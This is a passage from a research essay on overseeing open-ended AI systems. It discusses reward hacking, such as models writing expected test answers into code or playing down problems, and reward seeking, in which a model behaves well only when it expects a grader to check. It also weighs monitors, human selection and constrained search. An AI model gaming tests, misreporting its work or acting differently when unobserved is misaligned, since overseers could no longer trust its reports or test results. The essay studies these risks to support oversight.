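Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended AI with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward. They argue that training makes high-reward behaviour more likely, so the reward helps people predict what an agent will do. But knowing the reward is not enough to predict how the agent will earn it. Sims knew how he scored his virtual creatures and still did not expect tall ones that fell over. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AI systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems.

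The main advantage of a fixed goal is that it gives overseers something to check the result against, such as the hidden tests in SpecBench. Some checks for harm don't need such a goal. An overseer can test whether a robot hits a wall even if the search never rewarded it for reaching an exit. Oversight is hardest when the search produces a kind of result that nobody has thought to test for.

Sheth and colleagues also expect open-ended systems to be hard to trace, because small early differences can grow and make a result difficult to reproduce. But a result that is hard to reproduce can still be traced if its history was saved. Picbreeder's users found the skull only once, but the site saved its lineage, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive let researchers find the edit that caused a false perfect score.

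Hughes and colleagues make a related point about POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them. Each mutation changes a course only slightly, so people can predict much of what a course contains from its ancestors. A record of those ancestors is useful only if someone reads it, and it may not explain why a change had its effect. A goal-directed search can keep the same records, so the advantage comes from keeping them rather than from abandoning goals.

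Searches for variety can also help people oversee other models. The fooling experiments used MAP-Elites to find images that fooled a model across 1,000 categories, and a model retrained on those images was fooled far less often by new ones of the same kind. Sheth and colleagues cite a system that generates varied prompts to expose weaknesses in language models. They accept this benefit but reply that the same ability to find unexpected solutions can make a system's own failures harder to predict.

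A system can make a long run of discoveries and still leave parts of its field unexplored. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which an adversarial search found ways to beat strong successors of AlphaGo. The strategies were simple enough for amateurs to learn, yet the programs were still vulnerable to them after training through self-play.

### Varied training and reward seeking

Open-ended systems that train agents may also influence the agents' incentives. One possible drive is reward seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer. It differs from reward hacking, which concerns the action and not the reasoning behind it. The game-playing program that spun a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, even though it had no concept of reward. A model could also seek reward without hacking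 it, for example if it considered writing test answers into its code but solved the problem properly because it expected a grader to catch this.

This makes oversight harder because the model's good behaviour during a test could depend on whether it expects someone to check, and it might behave differently when it doesn't.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

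Suppose an agent gets a million practice attempts, split evenly among its environments. With 10 environments, it can practise the tricks specific to each one 100,000 times. With 10,000 environments, it can practise them only 100 times. But if the habit of asking what the grader rewards carries over perfectly between environments, the agent can practise it in all million attempts, however many environments there are. Tricks specific to one environment therefore compete less strongly with this habit when the environments are more varied.

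*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, describes when reward seeking would win. Each attempt in the model is either reward-seeking or local, and an agent can reach full success either way. The agent improves faster at whichever approach it uses more, and some of that improvement carries over to similar environments. In a single environment, reward seeking wins if it starts out sufficiently better than the local approach or if the agent improves at it quickly enough. Adding environments makes the carried-over improvement matter more.

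The rarer reward seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to take over. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the required number of environments by about the same factor. This result assumes that reward seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes that learning to solve a task directly does not help an agent solve it by thinking about the reward, though its author considers this unrealistic.

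Readers of the toy model also objected that thinking about the grader may have a drawback that the model leaves out. They added that general skills such as arithmetic help with many tasks without being a form of reward seeking, so varied training may favour these skills as much as it favours an interest in the grader.

The experimental evidence is mixed and does not test variety directly. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained each to believe that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Both experiments varied the amount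 of reinforcement learning, not the number of kinds of task.

The prediction is relevant to systems like OMNI, which train one agent on a growing variety of tasks and reward it for each. It does not apply to novelty search over images, where no agent learns from a reward. It also applies to systems that are not open-ended, because a developer can choose 10,000 training environments in advance. If the prediction is correct, it is a reason to monitor agents trained on varied tasks, whether a developer or an algorithm chose the tasks.

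### Keeping people in the selection

One proposed safeguard is to let people decide which results the search builds on. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why an automatic scorer can be an inadequate substitute. A scorer that checks only whether an agent completed its task rewards completion even when it would cause harm, whereas a person could withhold the reward.

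According to Ecoffet and colleagues, adding human choices to novelty search made it more efficient in early experiments. They propose testing whether this also makes the results safer, but report no such test. Picbreeder shows that people can guide a long search when they share the work, although its users were looking for interesting pictures, not hazards.

Human attention remains the main limit on oversight. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model on people's preferences to extend their judgement, but that would bring back the errors of a learned judge. Hughes and colleagues add that a system should bring unexpected and possibly important results to people's attention. A reviewer who sees only a random sample of results will probably miss a rare but dangerous result.

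### Restricting what the search may try

A minimal criterion can exclude unsafe candidates from reproduction. Earlier tests mainly measured whether a criterion helped a search succeed, and the version Gomes and colleagues tried helped in some mazes and hurt in others. The closest to a safety test is Ofria's filter in Avida, which worked only once it accounted for each organism's ancestors. This suggests judging candidates partly by their history, because a single test can select for unsafe behavior that it fails to detect.

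Constrained exploration acts before the system tries a candidate. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this stage deserves attention because exploration determines what the reward can evaluate. Sheth and colleagues suggest allowing only behaviours within a distance ε of known safe ones.

This rule limits novelty. If the archive contains all the known safe behaviours and k = 1, no permitted candidate can have a novelty score above ε. People could check each accepted candidate and add it to the safe set, which would let the search move further out. But with ε = 0.1, 50 of these steps could lead to a behaviour 5 units from the starting point, so small errors in the checks could add up. The rule also assumes that nearby behaviours are similarly safe, but a robot that stops just short of a cliff is close to one that drives off it. Sheth and colleagues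 borrow several more precise methods from reinforcement learning, including "shields" that block unsafe actions, but report no trials of them in open-ended search.

They also propose a complexity or novelty budget, which would limit how complicated an artifact may be or how much it may differ from the one before. They give no results for this either. The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues' experiment with a penalty that keeps an image generator near its original model. The penalty preserved variety and quality, as measured by other judges, but slowed progress on the optimized task. A complexity budget might slow progress in a similar way. It could also allow harmful artifacts, since a dangerous program or molecule can be simple.

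### Overseers that keep learning

Sheth and colleagues suggest that the overseer should change along with the system it watches. Researchers have tested this idea in art programs and image recognition, with mixed results. Retraining made Correia and colleagues' network much harder to fool, but Nguyen and colleagues' digit network could still be fooled after many rounds of retraining. Soderlund and Blair's critics did better when their training included examples from every earlier round, which is a reason to keep old examples when training a safety monitor.

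Correct labels were easy to obtain in those experiments because every image from the program counted as generated, without anyone having to inspect it. But to retrain a safety monitor, someone would have to determine which new artifacts are harmful. If people can't do that, retraining may only teach the monitor to repeat their mistakes.

Another proposal is to screen everything with a monitor that uses little compute and pass suspicious cases to a more thorough one. Wang, Zhang and Shao's auditing model found 74.9% of harmful edits and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. If 10 of 10,000 edits were harmful, a monitor with the same accuracy would flag about 637. Reviewers would still have to read them all to find seven or eight harmful edits, and would never see the other two or three. Screening would cut their reading by almost 94%, but it would not be enough where a single missed edit could do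 serious damage.

### Wanted and forbidden niches

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark to measure whether people can steer an open-ended search away from danger without stopping it. The researchers would give the Innovation Engine a list of wanted image categories and a list of forbidden ones. It would have to produce high-scoring images for every wanted category without ever producing one for a forbidden category. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to find as many different robot behaviours as possible without testing a single one that hits a wall.

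The task is difficult because useful intermediate steps may be close to forbidden ones. Because of goal switching, cutting off some categories could also block routes to the wanted ones. The search might still learn which categories tend to lead to which others, and use that to choose parents.

Avoiding every forbidden result also requires a very low error rate. If each candidate has a one-in-10,000 chance of entering a forbidden niche, a search that tries 10,000 independent candidates has a 37% chance of never entering one. To raise that to 99%, the chance per candidate would have to fall to about one in a million.

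Ecoffet and colleagues did not run the benchmark, and six years later Sheth and colleagues were still calling for safety benchmarks suited to open-ended systems. The image version would also need human checks, because a search could fail by producing static that the network misclassifies as a forbidden object, or pass by producing a forbidden object that the network does not detect.
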